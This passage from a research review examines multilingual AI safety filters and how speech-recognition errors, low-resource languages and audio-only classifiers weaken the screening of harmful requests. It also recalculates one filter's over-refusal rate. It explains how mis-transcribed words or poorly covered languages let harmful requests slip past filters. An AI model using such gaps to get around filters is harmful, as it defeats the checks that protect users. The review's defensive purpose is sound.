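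The filter's F1 for requests was 89.1 percent in English and averaged 87.9 percent in the ten Indic languages. Across all 11 languages, its F1 averaged 85.2 percent on harms tied to local culture and 92.3 percent on disguised requests. CultureGuard scored about six points lower than IndicGuard on the combined requests.

Bramhecha and colleagues also tested six languages that were absent from the safety training. The table gives F1 scores (in percent) for filtering requests and answers.

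| Language | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 training languages | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Nepali | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Assamese | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| Maithili | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Sanskrit | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Dogri | 76.9 | 80.5 |
| Konkani | 75.3 | 78.1 |

The paper describes the loss as a marginal 4 to 8 percent, but for Konkani requests it is almost 13 percentage points. The filter still performs well above chance in all six languages. Conditions favoured transfer, since most of these languages are closely related to a training language and use the same script or a similar one. Gemma may also have learned something of them in pretraining.

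The paper's claim about over-refusal does not hold up. On XSTest, an English benchmark, it reports that IndicGuard rejected 58.57 percent of unsafe prompts and none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 58.67 percent. If s is the share of prompts that counted as harmless, then:

$$100s + 58.57(1-s) = 58.67 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.0024$$

This is one harmless prompt in a benchmark of 450. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so the researchers probably mislabelled the harmless prompts. The reported refusal rate of 58.44 percent corresponds to 263 rejected prompts. Even if IndicGuard rejected all 200 unsafe prompts, the other 63 must have been harmless, so over-refusal would be at least 25 percent.

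### CREST and the claim of universal coverage

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) presents a filter for 100 languages that received safety training in only 13. The filter builds on XLM-R, a text encoder pretrained on those 100 languages.

First, the researchers translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages. Second, they ran each translation through XLM-R and averaged the resulting vectors to get one for each sentence. Averaging the sentence vectors e gives one vector for each language l:

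$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} e_i^{\,l}$$

Here N is the number of sentences. Languages that XLM-R represents in similar ways have vectors that lie close together.

Third, a standard algorithm called k-means sorted the 100 vectors into eight clusters. One contains Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other South Asian languages, and another contains Arabic, Persian, Pashto and Turkish. The clusters do not always follow language families. Swahili, Hausa, Malagasy and Somali share a cluster, although they belong to three families.

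Bansal and Mishra chose 13 training languages, with at least one from every language cluster: English, Spanish, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. They call all 13 high-resource, whereas Deng and colleagues classed Swahili as low-resource. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages, then used the combined examples to train XLM-R with an added layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe". How the filter handles a Pashto request therefore depends largely on what it learned from Arabic, the only training language in Pashto's cluster.

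#### Why train on high-resource languages

Bansal and Mishra trained separate filters on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested each in 15 languages of the South Asian cluster. The average F1 was 85.6 percent after training on Hindi, 84.8 after Kannada and 78 after Sindhi. For Sindhi itself, training on Hindi worked slightly better than training on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6 percent). For Assamese, training on Assamese worked slightly better than training on Hindi (84.7 against 83.9 percent).

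The Sindhi and Assamese training examples were machine translations and were probably worse than the Hindi ones, so these comparisons do not show that native data add little.

Clusters also mattered less in another test, on East and Southeast Asian languages, where a filter trained on Chinese scored 85.8 percent and one trained on Hindi scored 85.1 percent. Training on both raised the score to 87.4 percent, but the improvement came entirely from test sets that contain only harmful prompts. The score fell on the two sets that also include harmless prompts, so the filter may have flagged more prompts whether or not they were harmful.

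#### Scores in low-resource languages

The same problem affects the main results. The larger version of CREST has an average F1 of 86.3 percent in English and 84.8 percent in 11 languages that the paper calls low-resource. The small difference may make transfer look better than it is, because four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, where false positives cannot lower the score. The table gives separate averages for those four sets and for the two that also include harmless prompts.

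| Language | Four harmful-only sets | Two mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Javanese | 90.2 | 78.5 |
| Pashto | 86.9 | 77.1 |
| Icelandic | 85.9 | 76.2 |
| Hausa | 88.4 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 90.0 | 74.2 |

In Hausa and Thai, the filter scores about the same as in English on the harmful-only sets but about seven points lower on the mixed sets, probably because it flags more harmless prompts in those languages. On one mixed set, where half the prompts are harmful, it scores 68.6 percent in Thai, barely above the 67 percent that a filter would score by flagging everything.

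The smaller version of CREST, the only one the company behind it has released, also misses many harmful prompts. It caught 68 percent of the HarmBench prompts in English and 55 percent in Thai. These recall figures are calculated from F1 scores (80.9 percent in English), which is possible because the HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so precision is always 100 percent.

The term "universal" is too strong. Bansal and Mishra report separate low-resource scores for only 11 languages, including Thai, Galician and Slovenian, which have much more digital text than Twi or Wolof. XLM-R's 100 languages do not include six of AfriGuard's ten: Igbo, Shona, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The non-English versions of the six test sets are machine translations, so the scores also may not reflect problems with text originally written in those languages.

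A lack of cultural knowledge is a separate gap. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local norms, the larger version's F1 was 56.8 percent, which means it caught only about 40 percent of the questions. Bansal and Mishra also tested English-only filters on this set, which suggests the questions are in English. If so, poor language coverage cannot explain the result.

### Translation, transfer or new data

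A developer who needs a filter for a language such as Pashto can translate each request into English, rely on transfer from other languages, or collect new data. No study has compared all three with the same filter and test.

Translating text into English first allows the developer to use a strong English filter. UbuntuGuard's English conversations are the originals, so scores on them indicate the most that translation could help. Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5 percent on the originals and 87.6 percent when it applied the English policy to African-language versions, so a perfect translation would raise its score by about 11 points. PolyGuard did no better in English, so even a perfect translation would not raise its score.

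Machine translation is least accurate for the low-resource languages that most need it for content filtering. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared translating text and running an English toxicity classifier on it with running a multilingual classifier on the original text. The advantage of translating depended strongly on how well resourced the language was. Using a specialised translation model instead of Llama 3 improved results in 11 of 17 languages, mainly high-resource ones. Safety-trained language models also sometimes refused to translate harmful text, which left the filter with nothing to check. Translation adds a processing step to every request, which increases cost and delay. With speech, any errors in the transcript also carry over into the translation.

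Transfer avoids that step and needs no labelled examples in the target language. It is probably the cheapest option for Konkani and Dogri, which are related to well-covered languages, although the IndicGuard results suggest a loss of 11 to 13 points for requests. It is less promising for Wolof, which XLM-R's pretraining did not cover. Transfer also usually relies on machine-translated training data. Translation softened harmful text in the Hausa study, but *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found that it can also add toxic language that was absent from the English original. This happened in up to 5 percent of translations, depending on the language, and was most common in low-resource languages.

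New data can correct such errors and cover local harms, but creating it takes the most work. AfriGuard needed 30 annotators and ten language coordinators for about 2,000 prompts per language, and they had to read material on violence, abuse and self-harm. The prompts still began as English text from a language model. Having speakers write the data themselves would take even more work, and none of these studies measures how much better a filter trained on that data would be.

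Developers who use translation or transfer still need some native data to test whether the filter works. A test set needs far fewer examples than a training set, but it should include harmless requests that people actually make in the language.

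## How speech-recognition errors weaken a text filter

A filter that checks transcripts can catch a harmful spoken request only if enough of the meaning survives transcription. Researchers usually measure transcription quality by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a recogniser can add any number of words.

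WER counts every word equally, but a filter may depend on one or two words to detect a harmful request. Suppose someone says, "Tell me how I can burgle my neighbour's house while he is away," and the recogniser writes "google" instead of "burgle". Only one of the 13 words is wrong, so the WER is 7.7 percent, but the filter receives a harmless request. If the recogniser had written "she" instead of "he", the WER would be the same and the filter could still flag the request.

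Some studies use character error rate (CER), which applies the word error rate (WER) formula to characters. It suits languages such as Thai and Burmese, which do not put spaces between words. CER is usually lower than WER because a single wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Recognition accuracy by language

Omnilingual ASR (Keren et al.), the widest comparison, reports that its largest model had an average character error rate (CER) of 3.1 percent in high-resource languages and 18 percent in low-resource ones. The CER was below 10 percent in about 95 percent of the high-resource languages but only 36 percent of the low-resource ones.

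Many products use older recognisers. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper large-v3 and measured its word error rate at 3.5 percent on read English. Keren and colleagues found that Whisper's character error rate averaged 22.6 percent across 81 languages it supports, compared with 5.6 percent for their own model. Much of Whisper's average comes from a group of languages it supports poorly.

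The results for those 81 languages come from recordings of people reading sentences aloud, which are usually easier to transcribe than ordinary talk. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people speaking freely about pictures in 19 African languages. The table gives the WER in percent for some of these languages. The last column is for a smaller Omnilingual model that the researchers trained further on each language.

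| Language | Whisper large-v3 | Largest Omnilingual model | Smaller model with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 100.8 | 21.8 | 11.7 |
| Shona | 110.8 | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| Luganda | not supported | 31.9 | 11.2 |
| Amharic | 117.3 | 34.1 | 25.0 |
| Lingala | 78.4 | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Akan | not supported | 47.2 | 29.2 |
| Acholi | not supported | 60.7 | 33.1 |
| Tigrinya | not supported | 61.3 | 37.0 |
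| Ikposo | not supported | 84.3 | 69.2 |
| Average of all 19 | – | 52.3 | 31.5 |

A fairer comparison with English uses read speech for both. The test has read recordings in three African languages that Whisper supports, and Whisper's WER was at least 73 percent in each. The largest Omnilingual model did much better on read Lingala (12.1 percent), Shona (15.2) and Amharic (15.9), but its WER was still 41.6 percent on Luganda and 43.6 on Fula. Its training data may have included some of these recordings, so even the good scores may be too optimistic.

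Averages for language families can also mislead. Keren and colleagues report an average CER of 4.4 percent for 56 Nilo-Saharan languages. Acholi belongs to that family, yet the same model's WER on free speech in Acholi was 60.7 percent. The difference between CER and WER explains some of the gap, but the recordings probably explain more, since one of their main test sets comes from a mostly religious collection. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that recognition remained poor for the Nilo-Saharan languages among the six tested.

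Speech recognisers do worst on languages absent from their training data. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 121 percent in Bambara, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026). Omnilingual ASR did far better, which the paper attributes to the inclusion of a small amount of Bambara in its training data.

Training on more recordings does not always make transcripts much more accurate. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) found that accuracy in some languages levelled off early and improved little even after 100 hours of training speech. A language can therefore pass the 50-hour mark that Keren and colleagues use for "high-resource" and still have poor transcripts.

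### Errors that matter most to a filter

#### Swear words and slurs

Speech recognisers make more mistakes on the words a filter needs most. *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Whisper large-v2 to transcribe recordings of ten people reading 300 English sentences aloud. The word error rate was 17.5 percent overall but 30.3 percent for words that annotators had marked as evidence of hate speech. In one case, Whisper transcribed an ethnic slur as "cake".

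*ADIMA* (Gupta, Sharon and colleagues, 2022) attributes speech-recognition errors on profane words to their rarity in training data and to people often not saying them clearly or completely. Partly for these reasons, it argues for skipping transcription and detecting abuse directly from the sound. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) instead recommends training the recogniser's encoder to recognise hateful words.

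Some services also hide swear words on purpose. Azure replaces them with asterisks by default, according to Microsoft's *display text format*, and Microsoft may mask or remove any word it considers inappropriate even if the customer turns this setting off. Google's service masks swear words only if the developer asks, and then keeps the first letter, according to Google Cloud's *Enable the profanity filter*. Removal is worse for a filter than masking, because asterisks at least show where a word was. A developer who adds a filter after one of these services should check which setting is on.

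Recognisers can also insert offensive words that nobody said. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) examined transcripts that Amazon's and Google's recognisers produced from children's videos. Nearly one in ten videos had at least one highly inappropriate English word in a transcript. A filter would flag such a transcript as abusive even though the recording was harmless.

#### Dialect and code-switching

There is little evidence on how dialect affects recognition errors. Olufemi and colleagues list dialect as a difficulty for multilingual recognisers but do not measure its effect. For several languages, their test recordings include few speakers, so the error rate for Luganda, for example, may not apply to every region where people speak it.

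The closest figure for code-switching comes from Malaysia, where speakers often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in a single sentence. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 31.8 percent on 4,694 recordings of real Malaysian speech, about nine times its rate on read English. He did not separate code-switching from other difficulties, such as informal speech, so the share of errors it caused is unknown.

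Extra training on one of the languages did not help. Two versions of Whisper with additional Malay training had WERs of 42.3 and 60.7 percent on the same recordings. Both had lost most of their accuracy in other languages, which could explain why they did worse on mixed speech.

#### The wrong language

Some recognisers identify the language before transcribing, and misidentifying it can ruin the whole transcript. Olufemi and colleagues trained a small Whisper model on Luganda, which Whisper does not support, and ran it without specifying a language. For 124 of 638 test recordings, it produced long stretches of English. An English filter could easily process such a transcript, but the text would have little to do with what the person said.

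Keren and colleagues saw a related error in their simpler models, which sometimes chose the wrong script, especially in low-resource languages. Specifying the language in advance largely solved this in their more advanced models. A product can do this only if the user's language is known beforehand, and no single setting is correct for a speaker who mixes languages. Specifying the language is also not enough if the recogniser is weak in that language, since Whisper's WERs in the table above come from runs with the correct language specified.

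#### Invented and missing text

Whisper can output sentences when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli found that the large-v3 model produced words for 61.9 percent of 42 near-silent clips and 97 percent of 600 music clips. He explains that Whisper's decoder is a language model, so when the audio provides little information, the decoder continues with likely text, such as "thank you for watching".

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the invented text is sometimes offensive. Zolkepli also cites a study of more than 13,000 recordings of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Because of such errors, a text filter could block these speakers for something they never said.

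Training a recogniser to output no text for silence can make it miss real speech. One of the Malay versions produced text for only 16.7 percent of the near-silent clips, but it recovered 41.1 percent of spoken phrases, while the original model recovered 69.8 percent. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper both on clips without speech and on clips that did contain the phrases it tends to invent. His best version produced text for 2.4 percent of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases.

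Recognisers can also get stuck repeating the same text. Native speakers who reviewed transcripts for Olufemi and colleagues found these loops in 14 of the 19 African languages. In a Soga example, the model transcribed the beginning correctly and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times, so a filter would have missed whatever the speaker said next. The loops affected at most about 1 percent of recordings, and the Omnilingual models almost never produced them.

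Quiet speech can also go missing from the transcript. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested live dictation systems on whispered speech, and four of them left out 26 to 32 percent of the words. In one system, much of this loss came from a separate component that detects when someone is speaking. Relaxing its settings reduced the missing words from 32.2 to 5.7 percent. A better recogniser would not have recovered those words, because the audio never reached it.

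### How recogniser and filter errors combine

A simple calculation shows how the two stages interact. Let r be the chance that a request's key words survive transcription. Let f be the filter's recall when they survive and g its recall when they do not. The share of harmful requests that the system catches is:

$$\text{caught} = r \times f + (1 - r) \times g$$

The value of g is above zero because the other words may still reveal the request. If the speech recognizer transcribes "burgle" as "google" but the person also asks how to disable the alarm, the filter may still flag the request.

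All the values in this table are invented. The first row represents a well-resourced language and the second a low-resource one. The last two rows show the effect of improving only one stage in the low-resource language.

| System | r | f | g | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced language | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Low-resource language | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Better recogniser only | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
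| Better filter only | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Improving either the transcript or the filter alone closes less than half of the 41-point gap. Improving both adds more than the sum of the separate gains, because a better transcript helps more when the filter is stronger. Raising r from 0.60 to 0.97 adds about 17 percentage points with the weaker filter and 22 with the stronger one.

Developers cannot infer r from an overall word error rate (WER). In An and colleagues' English test, the overall WER of 17.5 percent would suggest that about 82 percent of key words survive, but the WER for hateful words suggests about 70 percent. No study has measured r, f and g together in a low-resource language.

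The best available evidence on whether transcription or classification matters more comes from English and Spanish. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) checked the transcripts of 1,954 recordings from MuTox and found mistakes in 21 percent of them. Correcting the mistakes improved the text classifiers only slightly and barely changed how often they wrongly flagged harmless remarks that mentioned women, Muslims or other groups. Bell and colleagues conclude that improving the classifiers would reduce this bias more than improving the transcripts.

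That conclusion may not carry over to Acholi or Tigrinya. In English and Spanish, r is already high, so fixing the recogniser's errors would help little. At a word error rate of 60 percent, most sentences would contain several errors.

Training the filter on faulty transcripts might raise g. An and colleagues tried this in English, but accuracy fell from 77 to 74.7 percent. They suspect the filter learned the particular mistakes in its training transcripts. Both versions still classified whole recordings more accurately than a classifier that worked directly on sound (71.4 percent), so transcription errors alone do not make a text filter the worse choice.

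How much a missed request matters depends on what happens to the original recording. In a cascade, the language model receives the same faulty transcript as the filter. If "burgle" has become "google", the assistant will probably explain how to look up a house online, which happens to be safe. The danger is greater when a capable language model can still interpret the damaged request but a small filter can't. A missed request also matters more if the transcript is used only for filtering and the model processes the audio directly, or if other people hear the recording, as in a voice chat.

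### Do direct audio models avoid the problem?

Direct audio models do not write out a transcript, so they might avoid recognition errors. Billa tested whether they really work differently from a cascade. His hypothesis concerns tasks for which the words alone are enough, which he writes as:

$$I(A; Y \mid T) \approx 0$$

A is the recording, T is the transcript and Y is the correct answer. The formula means that once the transcript is known, the recording adds almost no information about the answer. On such tasks, a direct model and a cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

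Earlier studies often compared a direct model with a cascade that used a different language model, so differences in reasoning could be mistaken for differences in speech recognition. Billa instead built each cascade from Whisper large-v3 and the language model inside the corresponding open direct model: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio. He then compared each cascade's answers with the direct model's, one by one. All six test sets were in English, and none contained harmful requests. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa for four of the test sets.

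| Task | Ultravox and its cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox behaved much like a cascade on tasks that could be solved from the words alone. When it and its cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. They also shared recognition errors: in one question, both mistook "mountie", a Canadian police officer, for "Amante", so they missed the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto.

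Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade, but not because it used sound better. It detected sarcasm only 52.8 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Both models still relied on something like a transcript. When Billa removed text information from their internal activations, accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information lowered accuracy much less on the tasks where words were enough. On news topics, for example, Ultravox's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 78.9 percent.

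However, this internal text can carry more information than a written transcript. Billa decoded the most probable words in Ultravox's last layer and gave them to a separate copy of Llama. The copy almost always agreed with Ultravox on news topics, but agreement on whether opinions were positive or negative was only 0.14. Ultravox had therefore used information that was missing from the decoded words. A direct model might similarly keep "burgle" as a possibility where a recogniser outputs only "google".

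Background noise weakened direct models more than cascades. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, the cascade with Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on tasks that needed only the words. The direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Billa attributes the cascades' advantage to Whisper's large and varied training data. That advantage may not hold in a language that Whisper transcribes badly.

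Ultravox's results suggest that a direct model trained on little Pashto speech would also mishear Pashto, but without producing a transcript that would show developers the mistake. Giving the filter a separate transcript only partly solves this. If the direct model and the recogniser mishear different words, the filter may approve one request while the model answers another. In Billa's English tests, Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade than Ultravox did with its own, so this mismatch is more likely with Qwen2-Audio.

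## Detecting abusive speech directly from audio

A classifier can also label a recording as abusive from the audio instead of a transcript, which lets it use loudness and tone. Researchers have built such classifiers mainly to moderate voice chats and posted clips, so the results in this section concern abuse between people, not harmful requests to a model. Most of the results come from recordings in Indian languages, from Hindi, which has a lot of digital text, to Haryanvi and Bhojpuri, which have little.

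### From recording to label

As in a direct audio model, an encoder first turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound. Recordings differ in length, so the classifier pools the T vectors into a single one, often by averaging them:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A small neural network then converts the pooled vector into a probability. As with a text filter, the system flags the recording if that probability reaches a threshold. Developers can leave the encoder as it is and train only the small network on clips that people have labelled.

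Averaging can hide a brief insult. Suppose one of the numbers in each vector rises when someone shouts, and it is 10 in one stretch of audio and 0 in the other 19. The average is 0.5. Taking the maximum keeps the 10, but then a single slammed door might also trigger the classifier. Gupta and colleagues found little difference between the two methods in their tests on Hindi. The best encoder reached 79.7 percent accuracy with the maximum and 78.6 percent with the average.

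### ADIMA and its follow-ups

Most of this work uses ADIMA, a dataset that Gupta and colleagues released in 2022. It contains 11,775 clips from 6,446 speakers in ten Indian languages, about 65 hours in total. The clips come from public voice chatrooms on ShareChat, an Indian social media platform, and last 20 seconds on average.

Three annotators for each language labelled a clip abusive if it contained swear words or abusive phrases. Their agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88. They labelled 43 percent of the clips abusive. This share is probably far higher than in ordinary conversation, because the clips came from conversations that users had reported.

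The share of clips that are abusive affects how well a classifier would work on a platform. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of abusive clips and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. On ADIMA, about 75 percent of its flags would be correct. On a platform where only 1 percent of clips were abusive, about 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

In *Multilingual and Multimodal Abuse Detection*, Sharon, Shah and colleagues (2022) compared audio with transcripts for detecting abuse. For the transcripts, they ran a speech recogniser for each language and gave its output to a text classifier. They also built a system that combined encoder vectors, transcripts and simple measures of pitch and energy, which they call emotion features.

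The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column shows the accuracy from giving every test clip the more common label, calculated from the clip counts in *Towards Cross-Lingual Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Settings with Few-Shot Learning* (Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024).

| Language | Always the same label | Transcript only | Sound only (Gupta and colleagues) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
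| Bengali | 60.0 | 76 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 63.7 | 73 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| Gujarati | 70.4 | 69 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Haryanvi | 52.7 | 68 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Hindi | 50.4 | 79 | 79.7 | 84.8 |
| Kannada | 65.9 | 58 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| Malayalam | 69.1 | 77 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Odia | 57.3 | 82 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| Punjabi | 52.0 | 78 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Tamil | 72.0 | 82 | 80.6 | 82.2 |

The system that used only audio did better than the one that used transcripts in every language except Tamil. In Kannada and Gujarati, the transcript system did worse than giving every clip the same label. Sharon and colleagues suspect that the speech recognisers, which were trained on other kinds of speech, missed abusive words and struggled with code-switching. The results may therefore reflect poor speech recognition as much as the value of audio.

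The combined system was the most accurate in eight languages. Part of its advantage came from a more elaborate classifier. In Bengali, the same three inputs reached 78.9 percent with ADIMA's original classifier, less than the 80.8 percent that Sharon and colleagues got from sound alone. The sound-only and combined scores are also the best of several versions in each language, which slightly inflates them.

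Accuracy is a poor guide to which language is hardest. Sound-only accuracy is almost the same in Tamil and Haryanvi, but it exceeds the first column by 9 points in Tamil and 28 points in Haryanvi.

Gupta and colleagues also trained classifiers on one language and tested them on another, using five of the ten languages. They report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive clips. A classifier trained on Hindi scored 79.1 percent on Kannada, higher than the 75.4 percent scored by one trained on Kannada. Scores on Tamil were between 71 and 75 percent regardless of the training language.

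Gupta and colleagues suggest that the classifiers relied on pitch, emotion and intensity more than on words. But the encoder had already learned from recordings in Indian languages, so it might have picked up words as well.

### Loudness and tone

Spiesberger, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Abusive Speech Detection in Indic Languages Using Acoustic Features*, tested this explanation without a pretrained encoder. They described each ADIMA clip by 88 acoustic measures, such as loudness, pitch and the length of voiced stretches, and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on these measures. They scored it by averaging its recall on abusive clips and its recall on non-abusive clips, so guessing gives 50 percent.

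When trained on nine languages and tested on the tenth, the forest scored from 70 percent in Bhojpuri to 84 percent in Odia. In five languages, it did at least as well as a forest trained on the tested language alone, although it had about nine times as much training data. The 88 measures contain no vocabulary, so some signs of abuse in ADIMA carry over between languages.

The main sign of abuse was loudness. On average across the languages, a randomly chosen abusive clip was louder than a randomly chosen non-abusive one 82 percent of the time, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.82 for loudness alone. All but one of Gupta and colleagues' neural classifiers had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.86 on Hindi, so they may have added little beyond measuring loudness.

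Loudness can easily mislead a classifier because it depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. Non-abusive clips also had only about half as many voiced stretches per second as abusive ones, so the forest may partly have separated lively conversations from quiet ones. Spiesberger and colleagues note that these measures tend to confuse happiness with anger, since people may be excited in both. A classifier of this kind might flag friends cheering at a cricket match and miss a threat made in a calm voice.

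*CoLLAB* (Phukan, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2024) provides further support for the importance of tone. It compared five encoders on ADIMA, and the most accurate in most languages was TRILLsson, which is designed to capture how people speak more than what they say.

However, Phukan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one language often did badly in others, especially those trained on Punjabi. Some of the conflict with the other studies may arise because they measured accuracy, which is sensitive to how common each label is. The more common label covers 52 percent of test clips in Punjabi but 72 percent in Tamil. Spiesberger and colleagues' score corrects for such differences. Phukan and colleagues then merged the ten single-language classifiers by averaging their weights. The merged classifier scored less than four points below the separate ones in every language.

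ADIMA cannot show whether a classifier detects abuse conveyed only by tone, because every abusive clip in it contains at least one swear word. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents an English dataset built to test this. Of its 32,561 clips, 6,728 have harmless words but a toxic delivery, such as a sarcastic or sexual tone.

Ba and colleagues synthesised 12,816 of the clips from sentences written by GPT-4o, using voices chosen for their character. A classifier might learn to recognise those voices instead of the tone. Intonation also differs between languages, so a model that detects sarcasm in English may not work in Tamil or Pashto.

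### MuTox

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) covers more languages and more types of abuse than ADIMA. Its annotators marked profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and violent or bullying language. They could also mark a clip as toxic for an aggressive tone or a veiled threat.

The dataset has 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. The test sets alone contain more than 1,200 clips per language, which rules out reading the 4,000 in the paper's abstract as a total. Toxic clips are much scarcer, with 38 in the Bengali test set and 89 in the Swahili one.

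The classifier uses SONAR, an encoder that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, whether they are spoken or written and whatever their language. The classifier can therefore learn from toxic English text and label Swahili speech. At the time of the study, SONAR could encode text in 200 languages but speech in only 57, so the classifier needed a transcript for the rest.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the classifier on recordings and on Whisper transcripts of them. The table gives the AUC for the six languages with the lowest scores on recordings, and for three others from South and Southeast Asia.

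| Language | Recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Swahili | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Greek | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Catalan | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Tagalog | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Bengali | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.80 |

English and Spanish have the lowest scores on recordings despite having the most training data. The researchers selected clips differently for those two languages, which may have made their tests harder, so the ranking does not show that abusive speech is easier to detect in low-resource languages.

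The classifier failed more clearly on Swahili. Its AUC on recordings was 0.69 after training on only English and Spanish, and 0.68 after training that included more than 1,200 Swahili clips. At a precision of 10 percent, where nine out of ten flags are wrong, it caught 61 percent of toxic Swahili recordings in one test set and 2 percent in another. The smaller set had only 45 toxic clips, so neither figure is reliable.

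The paper's main comparison is with ETOX, a tool that searches Whisper transcripts for words on a list. The version of MuTox that also uses transcripts doubled the average F1 from 19 to 38 percent. The version for recordings was still far better than ETOX in some languages. In Urdu, it detected 88 percent of toxic clips at a precision of 30 percent, while ETOX detected none.

Costa-jussà and colleagues also compared MuTox with Detoxify, a trained text classifier, in the seven languages that Detoxify covers. Detoxify's average AUC was 0.76, while MuTox's was 0.77 on transcripts and 0.72 on recordings. These results support the shared encoder more than they support skipping transcription. The comparison may favour text methods, though, because the researchers used Detoxify and ETOX to choose many of the clips.

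A better encoder seems to help more than a better classifier. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces OmniTOX, which outperforms its predecessor MuTox in 28 of the 30 languages. The new encoder raised the AUC by 0.052, while changes to the classifier raised it by 0.006. The paper is mainly about machine translation, so the gain may not apply equally to recordings.

### Adapting to a language with few examples

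ADIMA has about 800 labelled training clips per language, while most low-resource languages have none. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) tested whether an existing encoder could be adapted with only a few examples. The encoder, CLAP, had been trained to match sounds with written English descriptions, but not on any of ADIMA's ten languages.

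CLAP can label a clip without any labelled recordings by comparing it with descriptions such as "This audio contains abusive speech." This worked poorly, with an average macro-F1 of 53.6 percent for that wording and at most 65.6 percent for three other wordings.

The researchers then trained a classifier on CLAP's vectors, which raised the average to 76.6 percent. Finally, they adapted the vectors with 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 examples of each label in each language, so that clips with the same label moved closer together. They repeated each test with five random sets of examples. The table gives the macro-F1 in percent for the version that left CLAP unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it.

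| Language | No adaptation | Best average with adaptation (examples per label) | 50 examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 76.3 | 75.0 (5) | 74.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 68.9 | 70.5 (5) | 69.3 |
| Gujarati | 74.6 | 74.6 (10) | 73.6 |
| Haryanvi | 77.4 | 77.6 (10) | 77.4 |
| Hindi | 77.8 | 77.3 (25) | 76.8 |
| Kannada | 76.8 | 76.0 (10) | 74.7 |
| Malayalam | 76.9 | 77.9 (5) | 76.3 |
| Odia | 81.5 | 79.4 (1) | 78.8 |
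| Punjabi | 82.3 | 82.2 (5 or 50) | 82.2 |
| Tamil | 73.0 | 72.5 (50) | 72.5 |

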